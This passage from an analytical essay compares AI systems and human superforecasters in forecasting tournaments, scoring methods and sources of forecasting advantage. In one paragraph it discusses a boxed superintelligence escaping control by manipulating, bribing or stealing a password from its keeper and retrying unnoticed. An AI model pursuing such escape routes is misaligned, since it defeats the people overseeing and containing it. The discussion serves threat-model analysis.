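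### Outcomes that nobody has listed

So far, each example has had a list of possible outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage, who laid much of the foundation of modern decision theory in 1954, thought his theory applied only to what he called small worlds, where a person can list every relevant state of the world and the consequences of every action. He considered it ridiculous to apply the theory to life as a whole, and said nobody could plan even a picnic by working through every possibility in advance. Most decisions are made in large worlds, where the list is incomplete.

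The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call this situation radical uncertainty in their 2020 book of that name. They argue that assigning probabilities to a one-off political or economic event often gives a false impression of knowledge. They say decision-makers should begin by asking what is going on, which is very close to sense-making as Klein and colleagues describe it.

New ideas are the clearest case, because no mind can fully foresee its own future discoveries. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To make the prediction, he has to say what a wheel is, and by then he has invented it. A superintelligence would face this limit too, but open-endedness could still widen its advantage over people. If it invented things faster than they did, it would know about many new weapons or products before its rivals had thought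 of them, and the rivals' lists of possible outcomes would have more gaps than its own.

A forecaster can also set aside some probability for surprises. If 20 of her last 100 lists left out what happened, she might reserve 20 per cent for "something else". This keeps her from being overconfident, though it doesn't tell her what to prepare for. Kay and King are probably right that many precise-looking figures conceal ignorance, but they go too far if they rule out all useful probabilities for unique events. The superforecasters in IARPA's tournament forecast such events for years and were reliably more accurate than other people.

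### Acting without seeing far ahead

An agent can often get what it wants without a long-range forecast. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader suggests that people would ask a helpful superintelligence for plans that work without predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. The reader also objects that there is plenty of room for a mind to surpass humans without coming close to omniscience.

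One way to do without a long-range forecast is to keep measuring and correcting. If an error doubles every two days, it grows by only about 41 per cent in one day. A ship's captain who gets a fresh forecast every morning can avoid storms across an ocean, even though nobody could have predicted them when she left port. This works if new measurements arrive before the errors grow too large and she has enough time to turn the ship. A machine that observed and reacted a thousand times faster than people do could control some chaotic situations that people could not.

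An agent can also hedge, as the ambassador did by keeping a small team in the embassy. Pilditch recommends using research on decision-making under deep uncertainty, which looks for plans that do tolerably well across many possible futures instead of very well in the most likely one. Or the agent can remove the source of the uncertainty. *You can't predict a game of pinball* observes that players often improve by keeping the ball away from the part of the table where its path is unpredictable. A commenter replies that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool enters a situation where he has to perform like a genius. A company that can't predict whether a supplier will fail can buy the supplier or keep a year's stock.

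Chaos counts against one kind of story about superintelligence. In a version described by AI Impacts, a machine locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with the machine getting its way. The machine would have to predict many people in sequence, with each small error feeding into the next. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts such limits but argues that they would not stop a machine from outsmarting humanity. That seems right about plans with few steps. Bribing the keeper or stealing his password requires much less foresight, and if the first attempt fails unnoticed, the machine can try something else.

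Hedging and correction have drawbacks. Holding a year's stock ties up money, and a plan that suits many futures does worse in the most likely one than a plan made for it. Some actions also leave no room for correction. A general can send out a patrol and call it back, but he can't launch a nuclear strike gradually and adjust it along the way. For decisions like that, a superintelligence would have to rely on its forecast of the other side's response, and a mistake could be as final for it as for a human government.

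## Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and people

Theory can show that some events are unpredictable, but not how well people or AI systems predict the rest. The most direct test so far is to have both forecast the same events, then compare their forecasts with what happens. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs such contests, points out that nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted, so developers can't have trained their systems on those answers.

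Forecasting tournaments don't test much of sense-making, such as spotting a danger nobody has asked about or judging what a government's own actions would change.

### A prediction that AI would not pull ahead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that few real-world tasks are so constrained by human limitations that AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many other areas, they thought, most of the remaining error is unavoidable and people are already close to the limit. These contests can test that prediction.

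Their two examples were geopolitical forecasting and persuasion. According to the passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools", at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)".

AI would refute this prediction only by beating trained people, preferably working as a team, by a margin large enough to matter. A tie with them or a win over the general public would not be enough. Most contests also mix geopolitics with share prices, sport and the weather, so their results test the prediction only roughly.

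### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them, called dataset questions, from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events. Developers may enter systems that search the web or combine several models.

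In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system came from a company called Cassi AI and had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value means that the data don't reveal a difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

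Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers in some ways a better test of human-like skill. AI systems had already caught up on dataset questions in May, but that was less surprising because a machine can quickly look up how often a share price has risen by a given amount.

On 21 July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems answered different questions later. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question, and lower scores are better. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been settled by August 2026. Their median forecast scored 0.0830 on these and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The AI system Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220.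 The gap is less than 0.005, on a scale where always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

The adjustment would be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some questions and one side had more of those questions. Dominus found that the market is easier to beat when it is uncertain. But allowing for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006, in their favour, so it doesn't explain the result.

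### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its objections can be checked. Its main objection is that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made on a single occasion two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise as news comes in. Teams did better than lone forecasters in IARPA's tournament, so the 2024 figures probably understate what superforecasters can do.

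The human side also had an advantage, because its score is for the median of 39 people's forecasts, and a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had complained that comparing such a median with a single model's forecast was unfair. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

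In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also object that AI developers get many attempts. When hundreds of systems enter, the top one has probably been lucky as well as good.

Good Judgment also thinks the market questions are too easy to answer from databases. The institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says governments and companies ask about new risks for which there is little data. This is a good reason not to assume the tie would hold for such questions, but it doesn't show that people would win.

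The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had fallen below 90.

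One such case proves very little. A forecast of 92 per cent for something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, which is hardly worse than a perfect 0, and a forecast of 100 per cent risks the worst possible score. A long record of beating the market would be much better evidence, but Good Judgment's summary doesn't give the scores needed to judge that record.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that the results of another one-off round would also go out of date. It prefers a continuing contest in which people and machines update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

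### What forecasters add to the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. An entrant could therefore do quite well by repeating that price. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price every time, and called this the copier line.

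The table uses ForecastBench's published scale, on which a perfect score is 100 and always answering "50 per cent" scores 50. The figures are for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
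| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models, which lack the tools that competing systems can use, did barely better on their own than answering 50 per cent to every question. Seeing the market price helped them enormously, but they would have done better still by copying it, because their changes made the forecast worse on average.

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without this correction, a few among hundreds of forecasters with no real advantage would appear to have one by luck.

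Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price entrants were shown, but the scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and slightly more accurate. An entrant who copied the older price would have scored worse than the newer price, so the figure of 442 overstates how many would have gained by copying. The public leaderboard gives a fairer count, with 204 of 273 entries scoring no better than an entrant who copied the price.

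Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it led the same leaderboard.

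The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36 per cent seemed "about right". So both sides in the July tie had started from other people's collective judgment and probably improved it a little. They often had little room to improve it, because about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. The result is much weaker evidence of how either side would interpret a crisis that no market was following yet.

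### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest in which hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of oil or whether an American state will restrict data centres. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. One developer in Texas built the winning system with less than 150 hours of work. In the spring, people had taken the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen had come third.

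Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison in a project called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. It then combines each side's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

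The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. If the professionals gave that outcome 80 per cent, the bots would score −20 for giving it 65.5 per cent, about −1.25 for 79 per cent, and about −0.25 for 79.8 per cent. These three scores are close to the average results of the last three comparisons.

| Season | Professionals' average lead, in points per question | Statistically clear win? |
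|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement until mid-2025 but had nearly caught up with the professionals by the following spring. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won by larger margins on the questions where they did better. The results were compatible with anything from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 points for the bots.

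*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, is the latest comparison. The professionals led by 0.26 points, but two equally good teams would usually differ by at least that much (p = 0.935). The change since spring was also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784), so the last two rows of the table do not show steady progress towards an AI victory.

FutureEval addresses several of Good Judgment's objections. The professionals made new forecasts each season. In spring, they had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large leads over AI as support for its view, but the two 2026 results, which appeared later, do not support it.

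### Why a bot can win the Cup while the bot team trails

The Cup and FutureEval covered mostly the same months, but a bot won one and the professionals narrowly led the other. These results are compatible because the contests measure different things.

First place among hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill, especially with only about fifty questions. When Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings partway through, only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to fortieth. Luck is a less plausible explanation for three bots finishing in the top five, but these may not be three independent successes, because bots that rely on similar language models could easily be right about the same surprises.

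The human opponents also differ. Anyone can enter the Cup, so its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. FutureEval's professionals are closer to that standard, and combining their forecasts cancels some of their individual errors. In summer, four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, compared with nine in spring.

The Cup gives the most points to forecasters who are closest to the right answer for longest, so it rewards forecasting early and keeping up with the news. This favors bots, which can check every question every hour. FutureEval removes most of this advantage by scoring only the forecasts that stand when a question closes. But an adviser who never stops checking would be useful in a real crisis, so the Cup's scoring has merit too.

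The contests of 2026 suggest that the best AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that would resolve within months. FutureEval is the best evidence because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. None of the contests shows that AI judgment is clearly better than that of the best people.

### Winning bets

Some developers cite trading profits instead of forecasting scores. One of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, reported a 6 per cent gain since June on a portfolio that began at $100,000.

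The first result is hard to explain by luck alone, because a gambler with no advantage would have at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying his money that much. But it was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about accounts like that because they did so well. If enough people gamble aggressively, a few will get rich without any skill.

Even a profit that comes from skill may not come from better judgment about events. Astral Codex Ten notes that a person might need several hours to find a mispriced bet and could put only a few thousand dollars on it before the price moved. A bot can do this on hundreds of markets a week, so it could earn far more than an equally accurate person. The Preseen developer did not expect to repeat his success, because his system had already taken most of the easy money.

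Profit also depends on how much a trader stakes. Stair AI (2026), which sells software for monitoring AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches. It reported that 68 per cent would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. In 24 per cent of bets, the agent acted against the outcome its own reasoning favoured. An agent can therefore lose money even if its forecasts are good, so its balance alone doesn't show how well it forecasts.

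### Distant and rare events

The Metaculus Cup and FutureEval cover events a few months away, whereas governments plan power stations and alliances over decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead. His opinion is somewhat more credible because his employer would benefit from the opposite view. But good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test his claim properly.

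Researchers can't easily speed up tests of ten-year forecasts. If they ask a system in 2026 about 2036, the system will be long obsolete by the time they can score its answers. They could instead ask about events that have already happened, but then they would need a capable model that had read nothing written in the past ten years.

Agreement between forecasters is a poor substitute for checking their forecasts against what happens. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7 per cent, Preseen's gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. The similar estimates suggest that all three reason in similar ways from similar evidence, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

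Rare events cause a related problem even over short periods. Suppose each of ten possible wars has a 5 per cent chance of starting this season. A careful forecaster says 5 per cent for each, and a complacent one says 2 per cent. On FutureEval's scale, the complacent forecaster scores about 3 points more than the careful one for each war that doesn't start and about 92 fewer for each that does. If the ten wars are independent, there is a 60 per cent chance that none starts, in which case the complacent forecaster wins the season. A contest with 99 questions therefore provides very little evidence about who is better at judging this kind of risk, even though governments have more reason to care about wars than about car deliveries.

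### Forecasts of AI progress

People have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, including at forecasting. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years, which proved much closer. Early in the summer of 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning the Cup at only 15 per cent, and a bot won.

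In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the new view, but the FutureEval results also support it. In *Hurtling through 2026*, another forecaster reviews his January predictions about AI. By early March, his forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too cautious. He also thought AI had exceeded his prediction about papers in top mathematics journals, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

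These examples don't measure the size of the error. An event with a 15 per cent chance should happen about one time in seven, and after a year of fast progress, people who expected less are easy to find. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who extended the trend had long expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Their prediction was at least close to what happened.

If people generally expect too little from AI, forecasting tournaments between AI systems and people might not reveal it. Language models learn partly from what people wrote when AI systems were weaker, so they could share this tendency. Head-to-head scores show only which side is more accurate, so a mistake made by both sides gives neither an advantage. That mistake could still mislead a government that relied on their forecasts.

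### How much better anyone could get

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because no contest has shown AI meaningfully outperforming a trained team. But AI systems could be level with people either because both are near the limit of what anyone can predict, or because the systems are still improving and happen to be at the human level now.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses evidence that forecasting may be close to the limit of its accuracy. In a 2010 study, Daniel Reeves and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on film revenues. If thousands of people with money at stake can improve so little on a simple formula, perhaps little more can be predicted.

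The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replies that the percentages look small because sport is designed to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. A model based on how often each team had won did only slightly better than one based solely on which team was playing at home, and the market beat the win-record model by half that margin. So a large gain in understanding can raise the score only slightly. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent.

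His reply shows that the study is weak evidence for a limit on forecasting accuracy in politics, but the reply isn't evidence that there is much room to improve. On the ForecastBench markets, the superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the market price. This hints that there is at least some room, because the price was probably not the best forecast possible. There were only 57 questions, though, so the result could be partly luck.

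In July 2026 Alexander expected the next year or two to settle the matter. Meanwhile, the test may become harder to interpret because the people in it increasingly use AI. Riviere says he treats his company's system like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. If human teams can match the bots only by consulting them, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to count such a system as a "simple" tool to claim they were right.

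## Which capabilities would produce an advantage

In 2026 forecasting contests, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best people. If a later system is clearly more accurate, freedom from human bias is only one possible reason. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed seven advantages of AI in 2012, and only one was improved rationality. Research on why some people forecast better than others offers a way to tell the possible reasons apart.

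### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes the BIN model, which attributes differences in forecasters' accuracy to bias, information and noise. It illustrates the model with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25 per cent.

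Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that a coin will land heads twice in a row. The first has information because she learns the result of the first toss. She says 50 per cent after heads and 0 after tails, so her forecasts vary with the outcome. The second is biased and always says 36 per cent, wrongly believing that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The third makes noisy forecasts because he mistakes the result of a toss in another game for the first toss in this one. His forecasts vary as much as the first forecaster's, but the variation is unrelated to the outcome.

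| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

For real events, the model imagines adding up every signal for and against the event. The event happens if the total, Z*, is above zero. The forecaster has her own reading of the total, Z, and the three components are

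bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Z* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would be enough to foresee every outcome.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made in the IARPA tournament 30 days before each question closed. The components interact, so the benefit of removing bias depends on how much noise remains. They therefore averaged each component's contribution over all six possible orders of the components. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the weaker group's Brier score.

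| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals comes from less noise, about a third from less bias, and about a sixth from more information. The training course warned people about biases such as base-rate neglect, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise.

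Satopää and colleagues use "bias" more narrowly than most of the psychology literature does, to mean putting the chance of change too high, or too low, across the questions as a whole. They count overconfidence as noise. Anchoring would also be noise if one forecaster happened to start from a high number and another from a low one. Some of the improvement in the noise column may therefore be what a psychologist would call a reduction in cognitive bias.

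### Reading more, and faster

Current AI agents illustrate the case for an advantage in information. In his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), de Neufville describes how Preseen's agent interpreted election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another question, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He also says that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week, which is 80 times faster if he works 40 hours a week.

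De Neufville used to think AI forecasters would struggle because they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living. He now thinks this matters less, because people often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. A fast enough agent can look up historical frequencies and work through the details instead.

The 2026 results give this view some support, but analysis can't replace all of the judgment, because someone still has to choose which past cases to count. In late 2021, a count of recent Russian build-ups near Ukraine would have suggested a bluff, while a count of armies that had brought medical supplies to a border might have suggested war. An agent could produce both counts in minutes, but it would still have to decide which to trust.

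Some information advantages come more from a system's owner than from the system. According to the Hindustan Times, Mantic gives its AI paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which pundits its forecasts should draw on. A human team could buy the same data but would take much longer to read it. Some of the bots' information also comes from people, since ForecastBench shows entrants the market price. However, De Neufville says the bots can't always read web pages that people can.

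Fantasy football is a small example of how a machine can be disciplined and still lack information. Players pick teams of real footballers and score points based on how those footballers perform. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) analysed seven teams that followed chatbots' instructions. They averaged 499 points over eight rounds, close to the human average of 502 but about 75 below the top 1,000 players.

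The developer of one forecasting model told Reuters that machines have an overall advantage because people are swayed by a spectacular performance or a favourite player. The chatbots were about as restrained as the best fantasy football managers in buying and selling players, but did worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double. A former champion thinks models most often go wrong in predicting how long each footballer will play, because that depends on injuries and club managers' choices. Seven teams over eight rounds is very little evidence, but a system that avoids favouritism would still need to know who is injured.

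### Many copies of one forecaster

A machine can answer the same question many times, and its owner can average the answers. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, uses the BIN model to attribute almost all the benefit of simple averaging to lower noise. Averaging helps less when the answers share the same errors.

Suppose each of n answers has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two answers have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors has a variance of ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

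s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If errors are independent, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth. If the errors of a system's copies have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten answers cuts it only to 64 per cent of its original value, and no number of copies would bring it below 60 per cent. Averaging the answers of three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would cut it to 53 per cent, so they would be more accurate than any number of such copies, provided each person was as accurate as one copy.

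This limits how much copying can improve judgment. A thousand copies that guess from the same document will mostly repeat one another. Copying can still help with research, because a thousand copies can find a thousand times as much if each reads a different document.

In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus combined bots into teams of different sizes and compared each team with the professionals. It ranked the bots by their results on other questions and added them in that order. The best bot alone scored −4.51, which is like giving 76.5 per cent to an outcome that the professionals gave 80 per cent. Teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, clearly so from 30 bots up to all 173.

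When errors are strongly correlated, the formula predicts the small benefit seen in going from two bots to ten, though the differences among these small teams could be chance. But correlation can't explain why the large teams did worse, because in the formula another member helps a little or, if r is 1, makes no difference. However, the formula assumes all members are equally good, whereas Metaculus was adding bots with steadily poorer records.

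Suppose the best bot's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and its owner averages its estimates equally with those of a second, weaker bot. If their errors are independent, the average beats the best bot alone as long as the second bot's standard deviation is below about 1.73. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the limit drops to about 1.23. Shared errors don't by themselves make a big team worse than a small one, but they greatly reduce how weak an added bot can be before it does harm.

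Developers try to lower the correlation by mixing models from different companies. The spring contest's best open-source bot, which came eleventh, included xAI's Grok because Grok's answers correlated only weakly with those of the other models. But bots that combined several models did no better overall than other bots.

Running many copies of a system also doesn't correct a mistake that every copy makes. Suppose the system always gives weight to confident official statements, which predict nothing. Its forecasts will vary from one question to the next with the tone of the officials. In the BIN model, this variation is noise, even though the system always gives the same answer to the same question.

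### Practising on the past

A bot's owner can wipe its memory, give it a snapshot of the data from before an election and have it forecast the result again with different instructions. A person who knows the result can't forget it and try again. The Hindustan Times reports that forecasting start-ups rerun their systems this way to learn from their mistakes. Someone who enters the Metaculus Cup gets feedback on about fifty questions a season, while a developer could test a change on thousands of old questions as soon as they could pay for the computing.

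This kind of practice only works if the answers stay hidden. The language model's training data may include reports of the election, or its search may find a page that somebody edited after the result. Suppose a bot's true Brier score is 0.16, but leaks let it answer one question in ten perfectly. Its measured score will be 0.144. That 10 per cent improvement is about as large as the one IARPA's volunteers got from their training course, but it would disappear in a live contest. A developer who keeps the best-scoring version may even select the one that is best at finding leaks.

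Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) warned in an update for April and May that outside claims of parity with the best human forecasters all rested on back-tests, which use questions that have already been resolved, and that nobody had reproduced them in live forecasting. Live results published later came close to parity. The earlier claims may have been premature but right about where the systems were heading, though the back-tests alone could not have shown this.

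### Which design choices went with better scores

Metaculus also asks the people who enter bots how they built them. For spring 2026, it compared 33 features with the scores of up to 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions. The table shows some of the correlations, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Feature | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 |
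| Checked similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
| Extracted text directly from web pages | +0.33 |
| More hours of development | +0.32 |
| Tested on questions that had already resolved | +0.11 |
| Estimated base rates explicitly | +0.02 |
| Made the model criticise its own forecast | −0.07 |
| Combined several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Pushed forecasts towards 0 or 100% | −0.30 |

None of these was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Four of the 33 tests, the first four in the table, had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance.

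Two of those four features gave the bot more information, while the steps that most resemble lessons in good reasoning, such as estimating base rates and criticising one's own forecast, made no visible difference. This suggests that better research may help bots more than instructions on how to reason, and Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* accordingly advises developers to work more on research than on reasoning. But a model may consider base rates without being told to, and developers who had time to improve their bots' research may have improved other things too.

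The choice of model and scaffold both seem to matter. A scaffold is the program around a language model that directs its searches, tools, repeated attempts and final answer. Metaculus enters its own bots with a simple scaffold, which gives each model a summary of the news and nearly the same prompt. One of these bots won in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after the autumn 2025 contest and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. In spring 2026, none of its own bots made the top ten.

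But a more elaborate scaffold isn't necessarily better. Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* presents advice from 37 developers, and the first theme is that simplicity beats complexity. Many of the developers could not test their advice properly, so it is closer to informed opinion than to a finding.

### Better hypotheses

A mind might also gain an advantage by thinking of a better explanation or asking a better question. In 2021, reading more documents would not necessarily have led an analyst to ask "Why wouldn't he?" instead of "Why would he?". This is the least measured of the possible advantages because forecasting contests supply the question and score only the final probability.

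Satopää and colleagues suspect that unusual insight into the news mattered less to the superforecasters' success than popular accounts imply, and less than suppressing error did. This may hold only for well-defined questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by a certain date. De Neufville says that AI agents still miss connections, among other faults.

A study of business ventures comes somewhat closer to testing interpretation, because the people and the models had the same material. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more.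 An online sample of 346 managers made the same kind of comparison, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects under supervision and without technology.

The human forecasters' rankings correlated with the final amounts at between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the best human forecaster and the 50 per cent expected by chance.

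The gap is large, but 30 ventures is a small sample. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87. The human forecasters were also weaker than those in FutureEval, since they were managers recruited online and three investors rather than a team of proven forecasters. Still, the models could not have gained their advantage by looking up more about each project.

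Csaszar and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for such an advantage: a model can weigh thousands of features at once, has absorbed far more past cases than any manager, and gives more consistent answers. They mention lower bias only in a footnote, as a more contingent possibility, because models can inherit distortions from their training data. The study doesn't measure how much each reason contributed, and it is weak evidence of original insight. The amount a project raises depends on what thousands of ordinary people like, and a system trained on what people write could predict that well without having any new ideas about business.

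### Whether people still add anything

Csaszar and colleagues also combined the models with one another and with people. Neither kind of team beat the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was clear which model was best on these ventures only after the results came in. Managers who left the decision to a single model would have to choose it beforehand, and a team might still have beaten the model they chose.

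How people and machines share the decision also matters. Suppose a manager's forecasting errors have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large as the machine's, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging their forecasts equally gives about 4 per cent more error variance than using the machine alone. Giving the manager a quarter of the weight reduces the variance to about 13 per cent below the machine's. Adding a much weaker forecaster can therefore improve on a stronger one's forecasts if their errors differ enough and somebody knows roughly how much weight to give each.

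People seldom know how much weight to give a system's advice. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. They also cite work showing that an AI assistant's design affects whether people evaluate its advice critically or hand the decision over to it. People who accept every answer add nothing, and those who too often overrule a good system do worse than the system would alone, as most of the bail judges did.

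Some evidence supports combining human and AI judgment, but it comes from a company that sells a way to do it. Unanimous AI's *Hyperconnected Teams Outperform Prediction Markets by 7 Points in Forecasting Accuracy* describes teams of 25 to 30 randomly selected sports fans who discussed each basketball game for five minutes. AI agents passed arguments between them and turned the discussion into a forecast. The company says the teams beat the prediction market Polymarket. The agents didn't make their own forecasts, so the comparison can't show whether the fans would have improved a good AI forecaster.

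The best reason to keep people involved is that some of them have information the system lacks. The minority of judges who outperformed the bail algorithm apparently used facts that were not in the file. Such people become less useful as systems get more of the same facts, but a diplomat who saw a minister hesitate may have information that no dataset contains.

### Freedom from bias or greater capacity

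According to the BIN estimates, removing all bias from an untrained individual's forecasts would cut their Brier score by about 25 per cent, and removing all noise would cut it by about 55 per cent. A machine free of bias in the model's narrow sense, meaning that its forecasts have no consistent lean, could therefore have a real advantage over an ordinary person.

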